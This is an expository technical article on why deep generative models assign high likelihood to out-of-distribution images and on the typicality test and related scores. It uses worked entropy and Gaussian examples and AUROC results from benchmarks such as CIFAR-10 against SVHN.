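# Typicality tests and expected log-likelihood as out-of-distribution scores for deep generative models

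## What is an out-of-distribution score, and how can a generative model supply one?

A machine-learning model is not guaranteed to be accurate on inputs unlike its training data. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input comes from a different distribution from the training data, while an *in-distribution* input comes from the same one. For a model trained on photographs of frogs, horses, ships and trucks, a picture of a house number is OOD. An *OOD score* is a number S(x), computed for an input x, that a detector compares with a threshold to decide whether x is OOD.

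A deployed system needs such a detector because a neural network returns an answer for any input. A classifier of animals and vehicles will put the house number into one of its categories, possibly with high confidence. Even an ordinary input can cause this kind of error. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) cite an experiment in which rotating a handwritten digit was enough to make a network confidently predict the wrong class. If a detector flags the input first, the system can abstain or pass the case to a human expert. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, have this use in mind for fields such as healthcare.

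Good examples of what the detector should catch are often unavailable. *Extending the Generalised Pareto Distribution for Novelty Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Clifton et al., 2013) describes two such cases, jet engines and hospital patients. In both, records of normal behaviour are plentiful, but abnormal ones are rare and poorly understood. Even healthy engines of the same class can vibrate quite differently. The usual solution is to model only the normal data and flag whatever fits that model badly.

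*Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) applied this idea to neural networks and tested it on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Later authors take from Bishop the rule of fitting a density model p(x) to the training inputs and flagging any new input whose p(x) falls below a threshold. The corresponding OOD score is S(x) = −log p(x), with higher values meaning more OOD. The reasoning is that the network saw few examples where p(x) is low, so little data supports its output there. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) points out that the threshold is one-sided, so neither Bishop's method nor related ones would ever flag an input for having abnormally *high* density.

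Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also give a formal argument for the rule, showing that the likelihood is the optimal detector if OOD data are uniformly distributed. The best test between two known distributions uses the ratio of their densities, and a uniform density is constant, so the ratio ranks inputs exactly as p(x) does. However, real OOD data are rarely uniform, and deep generative models can give them likelihoods as high as those of in-distribution data, or higher (the *likelihood problem*).

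### How the model families compute log p(x)

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns to represent the distribution of its data. Many of these models train by increasing the log-likelihood log p(x) of the training examples, or a substitute for it, so they can provide the number that Bishop's rule uses with little extra work. Some families of models compute this number more accurately than others. Generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce samples without an explicit density, are unsuitable because their likelihood is hard even to approximate.

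*Normalizing flows* use an invertible function f that carries a data point x to a point f(x) of a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The likelihood is the Gaussian density at f(x), corrected for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x:

log p(x) = log g(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

Here g is the Gaussian density and J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) explains that, going the other way, from Gaussian to data, the density drops where the map expands a small neighbourhood and rises where it contracts one. For example, a one-dimensional map that doubles every number lowers the peak density from about 0.40 to 0.20. The formula gives an exact value. *Glow*, the flow used in many OOD detection experiments, works this way.

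*Autoregressive models* put the d numbers that make up an input in a fixed order and predict each one from those before it. By the chain rule of probability, these predictions multiply to give p(x), so log p(x) is the sum of the terms log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). This value is also exact. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) presents flows and autoregressive factorisation as the two routes to an exact density. *PixelCNN* applies the autoregressive method to image pixels.

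*Variational autoencoders* (VAEs) suppose that a hidden variable z, drawn from a simple distribution p(z), gives rise to each input through a decoder network p(x | z). The likelihood is then an integral over every possible z, which nobody can compute for a neural network. A second network, the encoder q(z | x), proposes the values of z that plausibly lie behind a given x, and with its help one obtains a lower bound:

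log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

E is the average over values of z drawn from the encoder, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. A low bound can therefore result from a bad encoder as well as an unlikely input. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also describe an importance-sampling estimate, which averages p(x | z)p(z)/q(z | x) over several values of z drawn from the encoder.

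*Diffusion* and *flow-matching* models turn noise into data gradually. In both, a differential equation can describe this process deterministically, moving each point along a path between noise and data. To obtain log p(x), one follows x back to the noise end, takes the log-density there, and adds up the rate at which the equation expands or contracts space along the way (its *divergence*). Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues (2026), in *StAD*, note that the computation needed for an exact divergence grows with d², so practitioners commonly use random estimates that are right on average and need computation proportional only to d. For diffusion models, Ranganath and Singhal (2026), in *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models*, identify two further sources of error, the approximate learned network and the approximate numerical solution of the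 equation. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, take a shortcut by scoring diffusion models with the likelihood of a single denoising step.

"Exact" here refers to the model's own density, so a flow can compute log p(x) without error and still fit the data poorly.

### Density, probability mass and entropy

For continuous data, p(x) is a density, not a probability. Integrating the density over a region gives the region's probability, or *mass*. A density can exceed 1, so a log-likelihood can be positive. For example, a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 0.1 has density 10 throughout.

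Most samples don't have to fall where the density is highest. Suppose a distribution on a line has density 5 over an interval of length 0.02 and density 0.9 over a separate interval of length 1. The short interval has a much higher density, but it holds only 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 of the probability mass, so nine samples in ten land in the long one. In high dimensions, the volumes of regions can differ by enormous factors, which is why the typicality test checks whether an input is in the *typical set*, where nearly all the mass lies, rather than near the peak.

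Pixel values are whole numbers, so a continuous density does not quite suit them. Nalisnick and colleagues added random noise to the images when training all of their 2018 models, which brings the model's output closer to a true probability. They call the resulting quantity a log-likelihood even when the input comes from a dataset the model was not trained on, as the OOD detection literature generally does.

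The scale of a density depends on the number of dimensions, d. Clifton and colleagues note that the peak density of a standard Gaussian falls from 0.0635 in three dimensions to 0.0016 in seven, because the same total probability is spread over more space. Papers on images therefore often report *bits per dimension*, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by d. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

A density also depends on how the data are represented. Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red-green-blue values to hue, saturation and value, which describe the same colours in other coordinates. The conversion alone changed the bits per dimension by between 0.18 and 1.76, depending on the image. Because the shift varies between images, it can change how they rank and which of them a threshold classifies as out-of-distribution. This dependence also weakens the optimality argument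 above, because data that are uniform in one colour system are not uniform in the other.

*Entropy*, written H(p), is the average of −log p(x) over inputs drawn from p. Suppose a source emits four symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. In base-2 logarithms, −log p is 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the average weighted by probability is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits. If all four symbols were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits. The most probable symbol has a −log p of 1 bit, well below the entropy, so an input's −log p can differ from the entropy because the input is more likely than usual. For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum, and the result, *differential entropy*, can be negative. For the uniform distribution on 0 to 0.1, it is about −3.3 bits.

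### Errors, AUROC and the benchmark datasets

A detector raises a *false alarm* (a false positive) when it flags an in-distribution input, and makes a *missed detection* (a false negative) when it fails to flag an OOD input. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. A developer with no OOD examples can still control false alarms, as Bomatter and colleagues explain, by setting the threshold so that, say, 1% of the scores on held-out in-distribution data exceed it. The rate of missed detections remains unknown because it depends on which OOD inputs the detector receives.

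Researchers use the *AUROC* to compare scores without fixing a threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The AUROC equals the chance that the score ranks a random OOD input as more OOD than a random in-distribution one. If three in-distribution inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two OOD inputs score 3 and 5, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Random guessing gives 50%. Below 50%, the score still carries information, but it tends to rank OOD inputs as less OOD than in-distribution ones.

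Papers in this literature repeatedly use the same few image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs in ten categories of animals and vehicles, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has 73,257 training and 26,032 test images of house numbers taken from Google Street View. Images in both are 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels, so d = 3,072. MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) contain 28 × 28 greyscale images, so d = 784. Papers often also use CelebA, which has over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with the images shrunk to a matching size.

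In the standard experiment, a model learns from the training part of dataset A. The test part of A then serves as in-distribution data and the test part of a second dataset, B, as OOD data. Papers write this pair as "trained on A, tested on B" or A→B. Small choices in preparing the images can decide the result. Bomatter and colleagues cite work by Heng and others in which the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 99.9% when the researchers enlarged the lower-resolution images and 50.2% when they shrank the higher-resolution ones. The detector was detecting blur caused by the enlargement.

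Bomatter and colleagues' results with a flow-matching model show how to read such figures. With the plain log-likelihood as the score, CIFAR-10→SVHN gave an AUROC of 10.5%, meaning that in roughly nine out of ten pairs, the model trained on photographs assigned a higher likelihood to the house number than to the photograph. SVHN→CIFAR-10 gave 98.0%, and CIFAR-10→CelebA gave 49.6%, which is about the same as guessing. Reversing the score would raise the first figure to 89.5% but lower the second to 2%, and someone who has no OOD examples cannot know which direction to use.

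Some scores need more than one model. An *ensemble* is a set of K models of the same data. For example, Bomatter and colleagues trained five models from different random starting parameters. A *posterior* over parameters is a probability distribution that describes how plausible each setting of a model's parameters is, given the training data. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato sample several settings from an approximate posterior and also treat these as an ensemble.

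## Why do generative models give high likelihood to unfamiliar data?

The likelihood problem became widely known through the 2018 experiments of Nalisnick and colleagues, who trained the flow model Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed bits per dimension for images outside its training set, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New photographs from CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464, close to the 3.386 of the training photographs, so the model had not merely memorised its training set. The house numbers in SVHN averaged 2.389, which is 1.075 lower than the new photographs. Over 3,072 dimensions, that gap amounts to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had a density roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical new photograph.

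Another Glow, trained on FashionMNIST, averaged 2.958 bits per dimension on new pictures of clothing and 1.833 on MNIST digits. The whole histogram of OOD log-likelihoods was shifted towards higher values, so a few outliers could not explain these averages. Glow models trained on CelebA or on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, also gave SVHN higher likelihoods than images from their own dataset. A PixelCNN and a VAE produced the same inversions as Glow on both main dataset pairs.

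Swapping the datasets removed the problem. A Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods than house numbers, and a Glow trained on MNIST gave clothing lower likelihoods than digits. Results on two artificial inputs may help explain why. For the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, a uniform grey square had 0.589 bits per dimension, far fewer than any real dataset, while random pixels had 15.773.

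Nalisnick and colleagues next checked whether one part of the flow caused the problem. Of the two terms in its log-likelihood, the Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be for unfamiliar data, but the term for how much the flow stretches space was much higher. They then built a version of Glow that stretches space equally for every input, so this term could not favour any image, and house numbers still received higher likelihoods. In the ordinary Glow, house numbers scored higher throughout training, so early stopping would not fix the problem. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glows changed almost nothing.

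### Do newer models have the same problem?

Diffusion models can give high likelihood to unfamiliar data. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, used a diffusion model's lower bound on the likelihood as the score and obtained an AUROC of 9.1% for CIFAR-10→SVHN. Dauncey and colleagues trained a Glow and a diffusion model on each of four datasets and evaluated every model on all four. The training set had surprisingly little effect on how the datasets ranked by likelihood. Bomatter and colleagues' flow-matching model fits the same pattern, since it failed on CIFAR-10→SVHN but not in the opposite direction.

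The table compares the AUROC of the plain likelihood across several dataset pairs, using results from two further studies, *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026).

| Model | CIFAR-10→SVHN | SVHN→CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST→MNIST | MNIST→FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10→CelebA |
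|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow (Kamkari and colleagues) | 6.3% | 98.7% | 7.3% | 100.0% | 39.1% |
| Diffusion (Kamkari and colleagues) | 6.4% | 99.6% | 24.0% | 99.6% | 36.0% |
| Residual flow (Kim and Yoon) | 2.6% | 99.7% | 88.0% | 97.9% | 63.5% |

The CIFAR-10 and SVHN results barely depend on the model, but the clothing and digits results do depend on it. Kim and Yoon may have got 88.0% because they used a different kind of flow, or because they enlarged the images to 32 × 32 pixels and copied them into three colour channels. The type of model can matter too. With FashionMNIST as training data and Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets) as OOD data, Kamkari and colleagues' flow scored 8.5% and their diffusion model 95.2%. An explanation therefore has to account for both the strong tendency and its exceptions.

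### The entropy identity

Part of the explanation is an exact identity. Let p be the model's density and q the distribution of the OOD data. Adding and subtracting log q(x) gives

−log p(x) = −log q(x) + [log q(x) − log p(x)]

Now average both sides over inputs drawn from q. The first term on the right becomes the entropy of q, and the bracket becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p:

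E_q[−log p(x)] = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If the model fits its training distribution perfectly, in-distribution inputs follow p itself and their average is simply H(p). OOD data then have the higher average log-likelihood exactly when

H(q) + KL(q‖p) < H(p)

When the model is imperfect and in-distribution data follow a distribution r, the right-hand side becomes H(r) + KL(r‖p). Kim and Yoon credit Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem with using this decomposition to explain the likelihood problem.

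With a perfect model, then, an inversion on average requires the OOD data to have lower entropy than the training data. This explains the asymmetry, because the inversion cannot occur in both directions. If q has lower entropy than p, a perfect model of q gives data from p an average negative log-likelihood of H(p) + KL(p‖q), which is more than H(q), the average for data from q.

For example, let the in-distribution data p be a standard Gaussian in each of d independent dimensions, and let the OOD data q have the same mean but half the standard deviation. In natural logarithms, each dimension contributes 1.419 to H(p), 0.726 to H(q) and 0.318 to KL(q‖p). Under a model that matches p, the average negative log-likelihood per dimension is 0.726 + 0.318 = 1.044 for OOD data and 1.419 for in-distribution data, so the OOD data look more likely. If the roles are reversed and the model matches q,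 the average is 0.726 for data from q and 2.226 for data from p, so detection works.

The ranking reverses more completely as the number of dimensions grows. In this example the AUROC is 29.5% for one dimension, about 2% for ten and practically zero for 3,072, because the gap between the averages grows in proportion to d while the spread of the log-likelihoods grows only with √d. The inversion can also occur when the centres differ. Moving the centre of q by m in every dimension adds m²/2 to the divergence, so the inversion persists until m reaches about 0.87.

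Real images resemble this example to some extent. Nalisnick and colleagues used a second-order expansion to approximate the difference in average log-likelihood between two datasets with equal means. For their constant-stretching Glow, the sign of the result depends only on the variances of the pixels. Summed over pixel positions, the variances of the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. SVHN's variance is lower in every channel, so it should have the higher likelihood whatever the model's parameters. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, raised the likelihood of both datasets. The expansion is a crude approximation, and the argument about parameters doesn't extend to the ordinary Glow.

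Low entropy alone does not explain the high likelihood, because a large divergence could easily have offset it. In the 2018 measurements, the divergence was too small to do so. SVHN images averaged 2.389 bits per dimension under the Glow trained on photographs and 2.057 under a Glow trained on SVHN. The entropy of SVHN is the same in both cases, so training on the wrong dataset added only 0.33 bits per dimension to the divergence. A good explanation must account for both this small increase and the low entropy.

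### Image complexity

A detector receives individual images, so it needs a measure of complexity for a single input rather than the entropy of a distribution. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, used the size of the losslessly compressed image file. They trained a Glow and a PixelCNN++ (an improved PixelCNN) on CIFAR-10 and computed likelihoods for a dozen datasets. Images of one constant colour had the highest likelihoods, followed by greyscale characters, digits and clothing on empty backgrounds. Random noise had the lowest. Log-likelihood tended to fall as compressed size rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and stronger than −0.75 for those trained on FashionMNIST, for all three compressors they used.

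They also varied complexity directly by averaging the pixels of random-noise images within blocks from 1 to 32 pixels wide, then enlarging the results to the original size. As the blocks widened, the images went from pure noise to a single flat colour, and the likelihood rose at each step. None of these images contained an object, so resemblance to the content of CIFAR-10 cannot explain the rise.

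If complexity distorts the likelihood, subtracting it should help. Serrà and colleagues proposed the score

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where both terms are in bits per dimension and L(x) is the compressed size. A compressor assigns short codes to inputs that it treats as probable, so L(x) acts as the −log₂ likelihood of a general-purpose image model, and S(x) compares the two models. For CIFAR-10→SVHN, the AUROC with Glow rose from 8.3% to 95.0%. The correction can do harm where the likelihood already works, however. With Kamkari and colleagues' flow, it reduced SVHN→CIFAR-10 from 98.7% to 77.1%, and SVHN→CelebA from 99.6% to 63.9%. Complexity is clearly a major influence on the likelihood, but removing it also removes information that distinguishes some datasets.

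Kim and Yoon's paper, which first appeared in February 2026, instead raises the entropy of the inputs. In a preliminary experiment they added Gaussian noise to the SVHN images only. Noise with standard deviation σ raises the entropy of the OOD data to at least

(d/2) log(e^(2H(q)/d) + 2πeσ²)

so enough noise must eventually reverse the inequality. With pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1, a σ of about 0.01 was enough to bring the AUROC close to 100% for Glows trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

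A real detector cannot add noise only to OOD inputs, because it has no labels showing which inputs are OOD. Kim and Yoon's method, *Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation* (SPEM), instead adds noise according to how much each image differs from the training data, as measured by a separate image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. SPEM compares the classifier's internal features for the new image with those for all the training images, takes the highest cosine similarity λ, and adds noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α, where α is a constant. The final score is the flow's likelihood for the noisy image. SPEM raised the residual flow's AUROC from 2.6% to 99.2% for CIFAR-10→SVHN and from 63.5% to 98.3% for CIFAR-10→CelebA.

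Most of SPEM's performance seems to come from the classifier, though. Using λ as the score, without any flow, matched or beat SPEM on nine of ten dataset pairs, and Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM outperforms λ alone. When they used artificial, less accurate similarities, SPEM reached 81.6% on SVHN→CIFAR-10, compared with 75.9% for similarity alone. But the plain likelihood had already reached 99.7% on that pair.

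SPEM is more useful as evidence about the cause. In one variant, Kim and Yoon gave the flow only noise, scaled by the similarity, instead of the image. The AUROC for CIFAR-10→SVHN was 99.4%. The flow could rank these inputs without any image content because its likelihood responded to the amount of noise.

### Local patterns instead of content

Why does a model of animals and vehicles fit house numbers so well? In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trace this to the way flows process images. They studied RealNVP, a flow built from *coupling layers*. Each layer splits the pixels into two groups, leaves one group x_a unchanged, and uses a neural network to transform the other group x_b:

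y_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) · exp(s(x_a))

The sum of the outputs s is added to the log-likelihood, so training favours large values of s. But large values also push y_b into the low-density tails of the Gaussian, unless x_b + t(x_a) is close to zero. The layer therefore does best when −t(x_a) accurately predicts x_b. An image has a high likelihood if the layers can predict one group of its pixels from the other.

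The two groups usually alternate like the squares of a checkerboard, so each missing pixel has known neighbours on every side. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any picture. A RealNVP trained on clothing accurately predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits, and s was largest in flat backgrounds and large patches of one colour. Simple images have more such patches, which connects this mechanism to the complexity results.

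Kirichenko and colleagues then made the prediction harder by splitting images into top and bottom halves. The first layer could not predict the bottom half well, but the second and third layers reconstructed the missing halves almost perfectly, even for digits, which a network trained only on clothing cannot infer from one half. The reconstruction worked because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. This method, like copying from neighbours, works on images of anything.

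Experiments that changed the architecture support the explanation. With a narrow bottleneck in the prediction networks, which limits how much detail can pass through, a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave clothing higher likelihoods than digits. The bottleneck helped a flow trained on CelebA less, and SVHN still received slightly higher likelihoods than CelebA. Other flows were trained on features from a pretrained image classifier instead of pixels. Those trained on CelebA or SVHN features had AUROCs near 100%, while the flow trained on CIFAR-10 features reached 73% against SVHN. The features had 1,792 dimensions, so the drop in dimension can hardly explain all of the improvement. However, the features also carry information about object categories that a flow trained on pixels lacks.

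The encoding trick is specific to coupling layers, so it cannot explain why PixelCNNs and diffusion models also give high likelihood to unfamiliar data. Reliance on neighbouring pixels is a better candidate for a general cause, since a PixelCNN also predicts each pixel from others. Kirichenko and colleagues tested only coupling-layer flows and hypothesise that their explanation extends to other kinds of flow.

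### High density with little mass

A model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns very high densities to images of house numbers, yet it never generates images that look like them. According to Kamkari and colleagues, this happens because simple images occupy regions of such small volume that even a very high density there adds up to almost no probability mass.

Their illustration is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The component for in-distribution data is broad in two directions (standard deviation σ) and very thin in the third (ε). The component for OOD data is broad in one direction and very thin in the other two, and has a small weight δ. The OOD component has the higher peak whenever ε is smaller than about σδ. With σ = 1, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, its peak is about ten times as high, but only one sample in a hundred comes from it.

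Dauncey and colleagues considered 784-pixel greyscale images with values between 0 and 1, and measured the total variation of each image, a simple indicator of complexity. All of MNIST fits inside a set of low-variation images whose volume is 10⁻¹¹⁶ of the whole space. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of generating an image from this set would still have an average density of 10¹¹⁰ there.

Kamkari and colleagues turn the idea into a test using the *local intrinsic dimension*, which is roughly the number of independent directions one can move from an input while staying where the model has placed its probability mass. For a flow, they count the directions that the map from the Gaussian to the data does not shrink to almost nothing. Their detector flags an input if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high and its local dimension is low. The AUROC for CIFAR-10→SVHN rose from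 6.3% to 93.6% with the flow and from 6.4% to 94.4% with the diffusion model, while SVHN→CIFAR-10 stayed at 98.7% and 99.6%, respectively. CIFAR-10→CelebA improved only to about 65% with either model. These figures somewhat overstate practical performance because they use the best pair of thresholds at every false-alarm rate, and finding that pair would require OOD examples.

Low dimension and low entropy are closely related, since data confined to fewer directions are less spread out. The geometric account also gives a reason why the model's samples don't reveal the problem. It does not explain why the density should rise on house numbers in particular, so Kamkari and colleagues rely on the local patterns that Kirichenko and colleagues found to explain that.

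### Is the model simply wrong?

If house numbers never occur in the distribution behind CIFAR-10, a perfect model would give them zero density. KL(q‖p) would then be infinite, and house numbers could not get higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and others therefore attribute the higher likelihoods seen in practice to estimation error.

Kamkari and colleagues object that flows give their own generated samples lower likelihoods than OOD data. Those samples follow the model's distribution p exactly, so a poor fit to the training data cannot explain their lower likelihood. This refutes that version of the claim, but a model that puts high density on images of house numbers still differs from the true distribution on those images. Kamkari and colleagues' own account includes such an error, confined to a region of tiny volume.

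Training does little to prevent these errors. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any model with bounded density, any finite set of OOD images and any number c, there is another distribution with the same density on every training image and a density of at least c on every OOD image. Their construction keeps the density unchanged inside balls around the training images, small enough to hold at most half of the probability, and puts the remaining probability into even smaller balls around the OOD images. Both distributions achieve the same training likelihood, so the architecture and the training procedure must determine which kind of solution the model learns. A flow can represent the difference between two datasets, since RealNVP separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN when Kirichenko and colleagues trained it to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN.

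An error specific to VAEs comes from the standard Gaussian p(z) in the likelihood formula. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, plotted the hidden variables that a VAE trained on FashionMNIST assigned to clothing and to digits. The two groups were clearly separate, but p(z) was too broad to distinguish them, so digits received a higher likelihood than they would with a p(z) fitted to clothing. Li and colleagues still regard the ultimate cause of the likelihood problem as unresolved.

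### Why tables of data are different

Most of this evidence comes from images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) tested a simple flow on 47 tabular datasets. The flow's likelihood had an average AUROC of 85.8%, the highest among 14 detectors. Its AUROC fell below 50%, the level of random guessing, on only one dataset, *yeast*, where it was 46.5%. Eight of the 13 other detectors also scored below 50% on that dataset.

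They found no failures under their formal criterion, but the criterion is hard to meet. A dataset counts as a failure only if most rival detectors beat the flow and every one that does wins by a clear margin, so a single narrow win by a rival is enough to keep a dataset from counting. The count of AUROCs below 50% is better evidence that inversions are rare.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference partly to weaker correlation between features in tabular data. They estimated that the intrinsic dimension was at most 2% of the number of features for the four image datasets they compared, and 70% and 81% for two of the tabular ones. Columns in a table also have no equivalent of neighbouring pixels, so a flow has fewer generic patterns to exploit.

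Their other explanation is dimension, since most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns. They prove a bound on the size of an inversion that grows in proportion to the dimension d when the features are independent, much as in the Gaussian example. To test this, they reduced images to fewer, approximately independent components and trained flows on them. Going from 1,024 components to 30 raised the AUROC from 8.4% to 34.9% for CIFAR-100→SVHN and from 12.1% to 47.1% for CelebA→SVHN. Both remained below 50%, so reducing the dimension made the inversion milder but did not remove it. For SVHN→CIFAR-100, where the likelihood already worked, the same reduction lowered the AUROC from 99.3% to 86.2%.

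## How is the typicality test defined and computed?

The typicality test can flag an input whose density is too high or too low, unlike Bishop's one-sided rule. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed it in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using a Test for Typicality* (2019) because they suspected that a model's densest regions can lie outside its typical set, the region where its samples fall. They took their definition of the typical set from Claude Shannon's work on information theory.

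### Typical sequences

Draw M inputs x₁, …, x_M independently from a distribution p, and choose a small positive number ε. The sequence is *typical* if its average −log p lies within ε of the entropy:

H(p) − ε ≤ −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) ≤ H(p) + ε

The typical set consists of all sequences of length M that meet this condition. It contains more sequences when ε is larger.

As M grows, the average in the middle converges to H(p). This is the *asymptotic equipartition property* (AEP). For independent draws, it is the law of large numbers applied to −log p(x), whose mean is the entropy by definition. The probability that a random sequence is typical therefore approaches 1 as the sequence gets longer, for any ε > 0.

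The four-symbol source from the earlier example has probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 and an entropy of 1.75 bits. Over sequences of 1,000 symbols, the average −log₂ p has a standard deviation of only 0.026 bits. With ε = 0.1, more than 99.9% of the sequences that the source emits are typical, although at most one in 2¹⁵⁰ of all possible sequences is typical. The most probable sequence repeats the first symbol 1,000 times. Its average is 1 bit, so it is not typical, even though it is 2⁷⁵⁰ times as probable as a sequence whose average equals the entropy. Typical sequences together hold nearly all the probability because there are so many of them.

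### The Gaussian annulus

The same thing happens with densities. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions,

−log p(x) = (d/2) log 2π + ‖x‖²/2

where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the centre. Let d = 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image. The densest point (the mode) is the centre, where −log p is about 2,823 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For a random sample, ‖x‖² is the sum of 3,072 squared Gaussian numbers, so it has mean d and variance 2d. A sample's −log p therefore exceeds the mode's by d/2 = 1,536 nats on average, with a standard deviation of √(d/2), or about 39 nats. The centre is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as dense as a normal sample, and a sample with a −log p as low as the centre's would be 39 standard deviations from the average.

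Samples lie at a distance of about √d ≈ 55.4 from the origin, and this distance has a standard deviation of about 0.7. This thin shell, called the *Gaussian annulus*, holds nearly all the mass because volume grows so quickly with distance in high dimensions. Between half that radius and the full radius, the density falls by a factor of about 10⁵⁰⁰, but the volume of a thin shell of fixed thickness grows by a factor of about 10⁹²⁴.

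The entropy of this Gaussian is (d/2)(1 + log 2π), or about 4,359 nats, which is exactly the value of −log p at radius √d. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, accordingly describe the shell as the set of points where −log p equals the entropy. For any other point, the two differ by

|−log p(x) − H(p)| = ½ |‖x‖² − d|

so measuring the distance from the entropy amounts to measuring how far a point is from the shell. Nalisnick and colleagues illustrated this with a Gaussian over colour images of 80 × 80 pixels, centred on a uniform grey image. The difference was smallest at distance √d from the grey image. Samples from the Gaussian never resembled the grey image, although no image has a higher density.

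### From long sequences to a single input

The definition of typicality concerns long sequences of inputs, so calling one point of this Gaussian typical goes beyond the definition. A single image is a sequence of length M = 1, and the AEP describes only what happens as M grows.

The extra step works for the Gaussian because its density p(x) is a product of one factor per coordinate. So −log p(x) is a sum of d independent terms, and one input with 3,072 dimensions behaves like a sequence of 3,072 separate draws. The sum grows in proportion to d but its random variation grows only with √d, so the log-likelihood varies little between samples relative to its size.

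The pixels of an image are not independent. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) points out that concentration around the entropy is hard to maintain when typicality is extended beyond simple cases. The only concentration results they knew of were for log-concave distributions, which have a single peak like the Gaussian, and for stationary ergodic processes, whose statistics stay the same along the sequence and can all be estimated from one long enough sequence. Many real datasets fit neither description. Barkley and colleagues still consider it natural to apply typicality to single high-dimensional inputs, but their example is the Gaussian.

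A mixture of two Gaussians shows how the step can fail. Suppose half of all inputs come from the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and half from a Gaussian with the same centre and half the standard deviation. Inputs from the wide component have a −log p near 4,360 nats, and those from the narrow one near 2,230. The entropy is the average, about 3,295 nats. Practically no input has a −log p within 900 nats of the entropy, so a single-input typical set with a small ε would contain almost no inputs.

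The definition for sequences still works in this example. In a large batch, about half the inputs come from each component, so the batch average approaches 3,295 nats. Testing a large batch requires only that the inputs be independent of one another, even if the dimensions of each input are dependent.

### The statistic

Nalisnick and colleagues apply the definition to a batch of M inputs that all come from one unknown distribution, and the test must decide whether it is the training distribution. The score is the distance between the batch's average −log-likelihood and the model's entropy:

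T = | −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H(p) |

A batch is in the model's typical set and counts as in-distribution if T ≤ ε; otherwise it counts as OOD. Computing T requires only log-likelihoods and an entropy, so the test works with any model whose likelihood can be computed or closely approximated, including flows, PixelCNNs and VAEs. It doesn't require mapping out the typical region, which is possible for a Gaussian but not for a neural network.

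The entropy identity shows what T measures. If the batch comes from a distribution q, then as M grows T approaches

| H(q) + KL(q‖p) − H(p) |

The likelihood problem arises when the quantity inside the absolute value is negative, meaning that the batch's likelihood is too high. The absolute value gives such a batch the same score as one whose likelihood is too low by the same amount. However, T also approaches zero if the terms cancel.

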